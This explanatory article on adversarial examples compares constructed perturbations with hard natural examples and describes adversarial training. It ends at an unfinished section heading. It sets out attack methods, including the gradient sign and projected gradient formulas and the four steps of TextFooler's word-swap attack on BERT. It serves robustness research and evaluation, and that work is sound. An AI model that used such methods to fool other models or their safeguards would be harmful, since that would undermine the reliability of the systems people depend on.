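# Training on hard natural examples and on adversarial examples built to fool models

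## What are the two meanings of "adversarial example"?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong but people usually handle easily. Researchers use the term in two senses. A constructed adversarial example is an input that somebody has made to fool a model, usually by altering an ordinary one. In the best-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda changes a model's answer to "gibbon". A hard natural example is an ordinary photograph or piece of writing that people handle but current models often get wrong. Developers train models on both kinds in the hope of making such errors rarer.

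### Learning from examples

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which take an input and return a label. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, x, that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network combines these numbers with its parameters, which are adjustable numbers (often millions or billions), and returns a probability for each possible label.

Training sets the parameters. It needs inputs with correct labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a panda, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program looks for parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

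average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f is the network and L the loss. The search relies on gradients, which are lists of slopes. The gradient with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly, and the program moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction, many times over.

The same calculation, with the parameters fixed and the input allowed to vary, gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel. Anyone who can compute it knows which small changes to a photograph would raise the loss the most. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, explains the method with a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction of change that raises the probability of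 "cat" and alters the picture slightly in that direction.

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) point out in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that a small average loss does not determine how a model behaves between the training examples, so the boundary between two classes could take almost any shape there. A model with a small loss can also give correct answers for bad reasons. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" will have a low loss in training but will fail on a cow standing on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training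 data but is not part of the task. The beach is a case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a version of the problem in which they controlled every quantity. The task was to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape gave the right label only 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, which made it a better guide than the shape. A network that minimised its loss on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training. On test data where the colour matched only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell to 17.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the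 same test.

The size of the distortion has a simple formula under certain assumptions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a model that predicts a person's occupation from a biography, with gender as the spurious cue. They assume that the model has captured the training distribution exactly, and that among people with the same occupation gender is independent of the job-related content. The model's log-odds for a label (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability) are then the log-odds that the relevant content justifies, plus a constant:

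λ(s) = log [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ]

Here s is the value of the cue. Suppose men make up 80% of the surgeons in the training data and 20% of the nurses, and the job description in a biography leaves the two occupations equally likely. The model will give "surgeon" a probability of 80% if the biography is a man's and 20% if it is a woman's. The model keeps the same constant when it is used at a hospital where the proportions differ.

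Larger and newer models still have this problem. Matton and colleagues list shortcuts that large language models learn, such as choosing option A or agreeing with the user. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. One test uses images of city cars and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations, and guessing would give 50%. A model with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, scored 31.2%, while another with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 86.4%. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with the result (0.05), although the largest model had only 3.6 billion, which is small compared with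 today's leading systems. In robotics, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a controller that had learned to associate tasks with camera views. When the experimenters swapped the views, it never completed the task they commanded and often carried out the task paired with that view in training.

More data from the same source does not help, because the new examples have the same correlation. Examples that break the correlation might help, which is one reason to train on inputs that models get wrong.

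### An altered panda and a swimming alligator

Teney and colleagues write in their review of related work that the term "adversarial example" covers both examples "purposefully generated to fool existing models" and "hard natural examples that current models struggle with".

The usual definition of the constructed kind, from OpenAI's post, is inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The panda example is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They computed the input gradient of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, for the photograph and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. That is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot see it. The network then labelled the panda a gibbon with high confidence.

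Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, quote the attacker definition but use the term differently. They gathered "real-world, unmodified" photographs from public websites and kept only those that a standard classifier got wrong. One shows an American alligator swimming, and classifiers labelled other images of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The collection, ImageNet-A, also showed that some classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. The graduate students who assembled it could label about 90% of the images correctly, while DenseNet-121, a widely used network of the late 2010s, got about 2% right. That score is out of date, but the car test of 2026 shows that misleading backgrounds still fool some models.

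Text needs other methods, because nobody can alter a sentence invisibly and changing a single word may change its meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of a passage and left the rest unchanged. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had worn the number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models of that period, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The models overlooked differences that decide the answer. Jia and Liang note that this is the reverse of the weakness in image attacks, where a model like the panda classifier reacts to a change that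 makes no difference.

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) collected hard natural examples in text for *Trick Me If You Can* by having trivia enthusiasts write quiz questions while an interface showed them a model's current guesses. In the paper's example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and the model answers correctly. The writer then replaces Pohl's name with his post, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds a detail about a disputed theme, after which the model's answer changes to Frédéric Chopin.

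### Why the border is blurred

The Brahms question fits the attacker definition almost word for word, since a person designed it to make a model fail. Teney and colleagues nevertheless count it among the hard natural examples, along with the questions from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), whose paid annotators kept writing until the model gave a wrong answer. Even the alligator involves intent, because somebody chose the photograph for the failure it caused. Intent therefore cannot separate the two kinds. The better criterion is how natural the input is, meaning whether it could plausibly turn up without anyone tampering with it. A real quiz could contain the Brahms question. When Wallace and colleagues read such questions to experienced players, the players answered 89.7% correctly, against 84.2% for regular questions. That gap could be chance, but the players also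 answered such questions earlier than regular ones.

An image can look natural without being natural in this sense. The altered panda looks ordinary, but a camera pointed at a panda is very unlikely to produce that exact pattern of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "unlikely to occur naturally". Photographing an altered image does not make it natural either. OpenAI's post shows an altered image of a washer that a model still classified as a safe after someone had printed it and photographed the print with a phone.

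Naturalness is a matter of degree, so some examples are hard to assign to either meaning. The sentence about Jeff Dean is grammatical English, because crowdworkers corrected the version that rules had generated, but no sports article would include it. Teney and colleagues cite the paper it comes from under adversarial examples in general, without assigning it to either meaning.

With reworded text, it can also be unclear whether the model has made an error at all. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) changed "contrived situations" in a film review to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped the model's classification of the review. Their human judges' labels for original and altered reviews agreed 92% of the time. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021)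 had people assess the individual word swaps in four such attacks, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. Both results can hold, since a review's meaning can change while the review stays negative. But if the rewording also changes which label fits, the model's new answer may be correct.

Hard natural examples have a similar weakness, because they are supposed to be easy for people. When Bartolo and colleagues gave their annotators stronger models to fool, the resulting questions also became harder for people, whose F1 score fell from 78.5% with the weakest model to 73.7% with the strongest.

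### Resisting attackers and handling unusual inputs

Developers who train on adversarial examples may have either of two goals. One is to resist attackers, such as someone who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a different sign. The other is to do better on unusual inputs that nobody designed to fool the model, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

These aims call for different measurements. Against an attacker, what counts is the worst case. Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, and measure robust accuracy, which is accuracy when an attack within that budget alters each test input. The corresponding loss is the average, over test inputs, of

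max L(f(x + δ), y), over all alterations δ within the budget

For natural inputs, the relevant figure is the average loss or accuracy, not the maximum loss. It is measured on data from a new source, where strange cases appear as often as they naturally occur. Attackers can also study a defence and change tactics, whereas natural inputs, such as photos of cows on beaches, do not change in response to the model. This is why OpenAI's post stresses adaptive attackers who know about the defence in use.

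Better resistance to attacks does not guarantee better accuracy on natural data, or the reverse. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that take both images and text, and finds that resistance to image attacks does not always go with higher standard accuracy. This is modest evidence, since it comes from two models and an ordinary accuracy test, but it is enough to rule out using one score as a substitute for the other. Teney and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that earlier methods aim at robustness to targeted attacks while theirs aims at better generalisation on natural data.

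Training on such examples raises three questions. What does each kind improve, and what does it make worse? What happens when developers mix the examples into the original data and treat each one as independent, as most do? And what information does mixing leave unused, if Teney and colleagues are right that shuffling discards the relation between an example and its altered version?

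## How is each kind of example made?

A program can compute a constructed adversarial example directly from the target model. Hard natural examples take more work because somebody has to find them among ordinary inputs or write them.

### Following the gradient

The easiest model to attack is a linear one, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

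Suppose that a positive score means "panda" and a negative one "gibbon", and that the perturbation budget lets the attacker move each input by at most ε. If the attacker adds δᵢ to each input xᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so the attacker can treat the inputs one at a time. To push the score down, the attacker lowers an input by the full ε where its weight is positive and raises it by ε where its weight is negative. Every term is then −ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

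change in score = −ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = −ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs.

If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights that all have size 0.01, and each input can change by up to 0.1, each change moves the score by at most 0.001. Together, the changes can move it by 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the score is the log-odds of "panda", an image that starts at 0.5 (a probability of 62%) can end at −0.5 (38%), which flips the label. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

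Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to argue that linear behaviour is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, provided that it has many inputs. The budget limits each input separately, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the shift without making any single change larger. Earlier researchers had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear.

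A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is close to a straight line:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

where g is the input gradient. The sum has the same form as before, with slopes in place of weights. The attacker now wants it as large as possible, so every input moves by the full budget in the direction of its slope:

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon, takes a single gradient computation. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 made a 2014 neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits.

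The altered image keeps the original's label, on the assumption that the allowed change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

The one-step method relies on the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used an attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

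xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α × sign(gₜ) ]

Here α is the step size, gₜ is the gradient at the current image, and Π is a projection, which moves an image that has left the budget back to the nearest point within it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, projection means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the program sets it back to 0.53. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the pixel goes down to 0.52 instead. The one-step method cannot make this correction. The attack is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

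No algorithm is sure to find the worst alteration within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues studied how much this matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks. Their evidence comes from experiments on small images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs), and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

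The budget is a simplified measure of whether two images look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues call for broader measures of similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 0.03.

Both attacks need the model's parameters. An attacker without them can compute the example on another model, and it may fool the target too. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that different networks often misclassify the same altered image. Hendrycks and colleagues cite later work in which most such images fooled only models of the same family as the one used to compute them.

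### Swapping words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives two reasons why the image method cannot be applied directly to text. Text is discrete, with nothing between "totally" and "fully", so it cannot be changed in steps of 0.007 the way an image can. It is also hard to say what counts as a small change.

Most attacks on text therefore search through possible replacements. TextFooler, the attack with which Jin and colleagues altered the film review, needs only the probabilities that the model returns. It has four steps:

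1. Delete each word in turn and record how much this changes the model's prediction. Rank the words by that effect, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest synonyms. Drop those that are not close enough in meaning or are a different part of speech.
3. Try each remaining synonym in the sentence. Discard it if a second network, which rates how similar two sentences are, gives the new sentence too low a score.
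4. If any synonym changes the model's label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the model's confidence the most, and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues tested this attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% when the attack replaced about 6% of the words. The attack queried the model an average of 1,134 times per review, and 4,403 times per news article of about 885 words.

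Gradients can still guide the search. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes a method that uses gradient size to decide which parts of a text to attack first. The method in the 2021 paper uses gradients throughout the search, and it cut one classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%.

In these attacks, similarity thresholds limit how much the attacker can change an example, as a perturbation budget would, and the result depends on where the attacker sets them. Hauser and colleagues concluded that with more reasonable thresholds, BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest.

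Loose thresholds also make the label less certain. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

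Results also varied widely between attacks. For two of the nine, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the result for unaltered text and fits the high agreement that Jin and colleagues found among their own judges. Copying the original label therefore seems safe for only some word-swapping attacks. Even when the original label still fit, the writing could look odd, and participants judged that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts.

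### Filtering photographs

The simplest way to collect hard natural examples is to run a model on a large number of ordinary inputs and keep the ones it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-A, the collection that includes the swimming alligator.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, such as labelling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. It excluded classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", and classes that often appear as backdrops, such as "valley". The images for each chosen class came from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and were found using labels and tags supplied by users. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because filtering would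 have left some classes with no images.

Two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, filtered the images by classifying ten crops of each one. An image was removed if either network classified any crop correctly. To exclude near misses, an image was also removed if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

Some mistakes recurred often among the surviving images, such as Persian cats classified as lynxes, so a second program kept at most 15 images of each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then selected by hand the images that were clear, correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes. The work took several months and produced 7,500 images.

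For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images, and the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the students chose 80. That is about one in a thousand of the original images, but it does not measure how rare such failures are, because the students stopped for lack of time and could have chosen hundreds more.

These photographs are unaltered, but they are not typical. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two collections of images through a neural network and compares the average and spread of the features the network computes. Two identical collections have a distance of 0. ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. The gap has at least two causes, the filter and the new image sources, and the measurement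 does not separate their effects.

The estimate that people can label about 90% of the images comes from the graduate students, who knew the classes unusually well.

### Filtering machine-written endings

Filtering can also select parts of an example. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test in which a model reads the start of a description and chooses the most likely of four endings. The openings and correct endings come from video captions and how-to articles on WikiHow. A machine wrote the wrong endings, one of which advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

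An earlier version of the test, SWAG, became too easy within months, when BERT scored 86.7% on it. BERT still scored 74.8% when trained on the endings alone, because it had learned to detect the style of the language model that wrote the wrong endings. For the new test, Zellers and colleagues generated wrong endings with a better language model, OpenAI's first GPT, and filtered them with a stronger model, BERT-Large.

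In each round of filtering, a program split the questions at random into two parts and trained BERT-Large on the first to tell real endings from machine-written ones. It then ran BERT-Large on the second part and replaced the easily detected wrong endings with new ones from GPT. The rounds continued until BERT-Large's accuracy stopped falling.

In the WikiHow questions, longer endings were easier for the filter to detect because they gave GPT more chances to make a mistake. The filter's accuracy settled at about 35% with endings of one sentence, 40% with two and 50% with three, compared with 25% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, a length at which people found the mistakes obvious and BERT-Large usually missed them.

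The video captions were shorter, and the filter kept some wrong endings that were quite plausible, so people picked the right one only 60% of the time. Crowdworkers therefore rated the endings, and the program replaced any wrong ending they found realistic. After several rounds, human accuracy on the captions reached 94%. On the finished test of about 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

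These examples are not quite natural. People wrote the openings and correct endings, but nobody would write most of the wrong endings, and a program selected them to fool one model. In that respect the examples resemble constructed ones, though they are not small alterations of existing examples.

The machine-written parts are also poor by today's standards. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. The model flagged utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions, such as an ending that recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It also flagged more than one acceptable answer in 8.0%.

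The implausible wording is partly deliberate, since the wrong endings had to look absurd to people. These endings were hard for BERT-Large, but newer models can detect the implausible wording too, so they often don't need the opening to answer correctly. When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the opening or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered about 92% of the questions correctly with the opening and about 70% without it.

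### Writing against a live model

People can also write hard examples from scratch while a model responds to each attempt, as the trivia enthusiasts did with their quiz questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues used this model-in-the-loop method for reading comprehension. A crowdworker read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer in the passage. The model then answered the question. If the two answers overlapped by more than 40% on the F1 score, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Otherwise, the question went into the collection. The threshold allowed for harmless differences, such as "New York City" for "New York".

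Bartolo and colleagues repeated the exercise with three models, each stronger than the one before, and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat BiDAF, a model from before BERT, in 59.4% of attempts, BERT in 47.1%, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, in 44.0%. Stronger models also changed how people wrote. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD, the ordinary question set the three models had trained on. It averages two in the questions that beat RoBERTa, so a model has less chance of finding the answer by matching words.

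A model can also fail on a question because the question is unanswerable. For the validation and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues gave each question to three other people and discarded it if none of them found the writer's answer. Between 82.6% and 88.0% of the questions passed, with the lowest rate for those written to fool RoBERTa. They did not check every training question this way, but they discarded all the work of anyone whose questions often failed the check. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

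Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used a similar procedure for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The writer received a text and a target label and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probability for each label. One text describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The statement "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field" follows from the text, but the model labeled it "neither".

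Writers had five tries to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a statement fooled the model, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Over the whole project, the model's answer differed from the writer's label for 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these (9.5% of all statements) as model errors.

The procedure ran for three rounds, with a stronger model each time. The first model was BERT-Large. For the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa on data that included examples from the earlier rounds. A randomly chosen copy answered each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. The rate of confirmed errors was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used texts from a wider range of sources. On average,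 a confirmed error took almost five minutes of work.

Adversarial NLI's development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. Most of its 162,865 training examples are statements that failed to fool the model, and nobody checked the labels of those statements. These failed attempts make up more than four-fifths of everything the writers produced.

### How natural are the natural examples?

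Both filtering and writing select examples on which a model's answer differs from the given label, and either the model or the label may be wrong. The more accurate the model, the larger the share of selected examples that are mislabelled. Suppose that 100 labels in a pool of 10,000 are wrong, and that a model answers 95% of the other 9,900 examples correctly. A filter that keeps the examples where the two differ will keep 495 correctly labelled examples and nearly all of the 100 mislabelled ones, so about 17% of the result is mislabelled. If the model instead answers 99% of those 9,900 correctly, the filter keeps only 99 correctly labelled examples, and about half of the result is mislabelled.

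In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language test sets with 18 models. Their program, adapted from AFLite, trains many small classifiers on what the filter model has learned and removes the examples that enough of them get right. For two of the test sets, five people had labelled every example. The stronger the filter model, the less those people had agreed about the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

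Careful checking by people keeps mislabelled and ambiguous examples rare. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, had ten volunteers mark the labelled object in every ImageNet-A image. They dropped 127 of the 7,500 images, or 1.7%, because these showed objects from several classes, had the wrong label or were unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label. One image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. In Adversarial NLI, an expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round judged 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

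Li and colleagues also examined why the correctly labelled images are hard. Backgrounds in ImageNet-A are more cluttered and unusual than in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and they take up more of the picture. For example, stingrays lie on the shore, and foxes appear tiny in the frame. When the researchers cropped each image to the labelled object, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and almost any change would lead it to classify a few correctly. But models not used in the filtering also improved. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, went from 5.9% to 34.8%, and EfficientNet-B7, one of the best classifiers of the time, went from 38.1% to 49.3%.

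Cropping also enlarges the object, so Li and colleagues ran ResNet-50 again with the objects kept at roughly their original size. Its accuracy was then 16.9%, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from the larger object. Much of ImageNet-A therefore tests the ability to find the object in the picture, so its stingray images may teach a model less about what a stingray looks like than a developer would expect from the labels.

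The filter selected images that were harder for people as well as for the model. Li and colleagues made a smaller set of 3,286 cropped images that ResNet-50 still got wrong, and tested two people on 600 of them. The two people scored 79.5% and 76.7%, although both had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their scores were also well below the 90% estimate for ImageNet-A, but they are not directly comparable with it, because the smaller set had gone through the filter a second time and the two people had trained on only three pictures per class.

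Filtered and written examples also depend on the particular model used to select them. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, a strong filter made the test harder for every model, and most of all for models built on the same network as the filter. Those models dropped several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which was already last. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. The written collections showed signs of the same effect. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa-Large, the model that the writers had worked against, scored clearly below chance, while most other models scored near chance.

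Some adversarial examples depend on a single training run of the model they were written to fool. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data from a different random starting point. The original model had answered none of the validation questions written against it exactly right, but the retrained copies answered 19.7% of them exactly right. About a fifth of the questions had therefore exploited a quirk of one trained network rather than a general weakness of BERT. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models while collecting examples, as Nie and colleagues did after their first round.

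### Which examples have a partner?

The methods also differ in whether each example comes with an original version. An altered panda photograph comes with the original, and both have the same correct label. A review with swapped words also comes with its original, though it is less certain that the two share a label. A photograph selected by filtering has no such counterpart. For example, the 80 dragonfly pictures don't come with easier versions that differ only in the feature that misled ResNet-50.

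Written examples fall in between. Adversarial NLI has about 16 statements per text, and *Beat the AI* has about four questions per passage, so many examples share most of their words. But the writers were trying to beat a model and did not have to make statements about the same text similar. In counterfactual editing, by contrast, people change an example just enough to give it a different label.

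| | Image altered by gradient | Text with swapped words | Filtered photograph (ImageNet-A) | Filtered machine-written endings (HellaSwag) | Text written against a live model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | An ordinary image plus a computed pattern | An ordinary text plus synonyms | Photographs on public websites | Human openings and right endings, wrong endings from GPT | Crowdworkers who respond to a model's answers |
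| **Closeness to real data** | Looks ordinary, but a camera would almost never produce it | People identify 60% as computer-altered | Real, but far from typical ImageNet photographs (distance of 50 against 0.99) | Wrong endings often read as nonsense | Ordinary language, with harder questions than usual |
| **Unaltered partner** | Yes, with the same label | Yes, usually with the same label | No | No, though right and wrong endings share an opening | No, though several examples share a passage |
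| **Certainty of the label** | High if the budget is small | Varies widely with the attack | High after checking by hand, with about 2% unsuitable images | 8% of questions have more than one acceptable answer | Good where other people checked it, lower in training data |
| **Dependence on one model** | High, though some examples fool other models | High, since the search stops when one model fails | Moderate, since the images also fool other classifiers | High, since newer models detect flaws that BERT-Large missed | Moderate, and lower with several models in the loop |
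| **Cost** | One or more gradient computations | Hundreds to thousands of queries per text | Months of work by graduate students | Repeated training of the filter, plus crowdworkers | About 75 cents per question, or five minutes per confirmed error |

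## How does mixing adversarial examples into training data work?

Mixing adds a second term to the training loss. The training program computes the usual loss on an original example, x, and on an adversarial one, x′, and minimises a weighted average:

mixed loss = a × L(f(x), y) + (1 − a) × L(f(x′), y′)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Training is ordinary when a = 1 and uses only adversarial examples when a = 0. If x′ is an altered copy of x, its label y′ is the same as y.

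Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this weighted form in 2014. Their first guess for a, 0.5, worked well enough that they tried no other value. Christian Szegedy and other researchers had already trained on a mixture of original and altered images, but their way of computing the alterations was too slow for extensive experiments. The fast gradient sign method was quick enough to run at every training step, so Goodfellow and colleagues could always compute the altered images using the network's current parameters.

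### What the weight does

A linear model with two inputs shows the effect of a. Suppose the first input measures body shape and is 1 for a panda and −1 for a gibbon. The second measures fur texture, a much weaker cue, and is 0.1 for a panda and −0.1 for a gibbon. The current weights are 1 for shape and 10 for texture, and a positive score means "panda". The perturbation budget is 0.2.

The batch holds one photograph of each animal. The gibbon's numbers are the panda's with the signs reversed, so both photographs lead to the same update and this example follows only the panda. The panda's score is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0, which gives "panda" a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. The attack lowers both inputs by 0.2, to 0.8 and −0.1. This lowers the score to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the probability to 45%, and raises the loss to 0.80.

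In this model, a training step of size 1 changes each weight by the input's value times the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. That probability is 0.119 for the original and 0.550 for the altered version.

| a | Change in the shape weight | Change in the texture weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (originals only) | +0.119 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | +0.151 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | +0.280 | −0.022 |
| 0 (altered only) | +0.440 | −0.055 |

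Training on the original image raises the texture weight because texture helps to identify an unaltered panda, while training on the altered image lowers it because the attacker can reverse the texture. The two effects cancel at a = 0.82. At a = 0.5, the two images are weighted equally, but the altered one still accounts for almost four-fifths of the change in the shape weight because the model does much worse on it.

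### Mixing at ImageNet scale

The early experiments used small images, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied mixing to ImageNet with the Inception v3 network. The program replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with altered versions, so no batch contained both an image and its altered version. Each altered image counted 0.3 times as much as an original, which corresponds to a = 16 / (16 + 0.3 × 16), or about 0.77.

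Kurakin and colleagues also chose a random limit for each image on how much its pixels could change, up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, because networks trained with one fixed limit had resisted only alterations of that size.

Kurakin and colleagues found a problem with one attack, the fast gradient sign method. A network trained on images from this method scored 88.7% on test images that the same method had altered by up to 8 levels, but only 76.6% on unaltered ones. An attack should not make images easier to classify. The method uses the correct label to compute the pattern it adds to each image, and they concluded that the network had learned to identify the label from the pattern, which they called label leaking. In their main experiments, they avoided this by using a one-step attack that doesn't require the correct label and instead pushes each image towards the label the network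 rates least likely.

With that attack, mixing lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. On handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that mixing reduced the error rate on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as a regularizer, which makes the training data harder to fit. This helps when a network would otherwise memorise a small dataset, but it can lower accuracy on ImageNet, where networks of the time still made many errors on the training images.

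Robust accuracy against the one-step attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5% at a budget of 8 levels. It rose only from 1.8% to 3.0% against a many-step version of the same attack. The network had therefore learned to resist little beyond the kind of attack it trained on.

### Training on the worst case only

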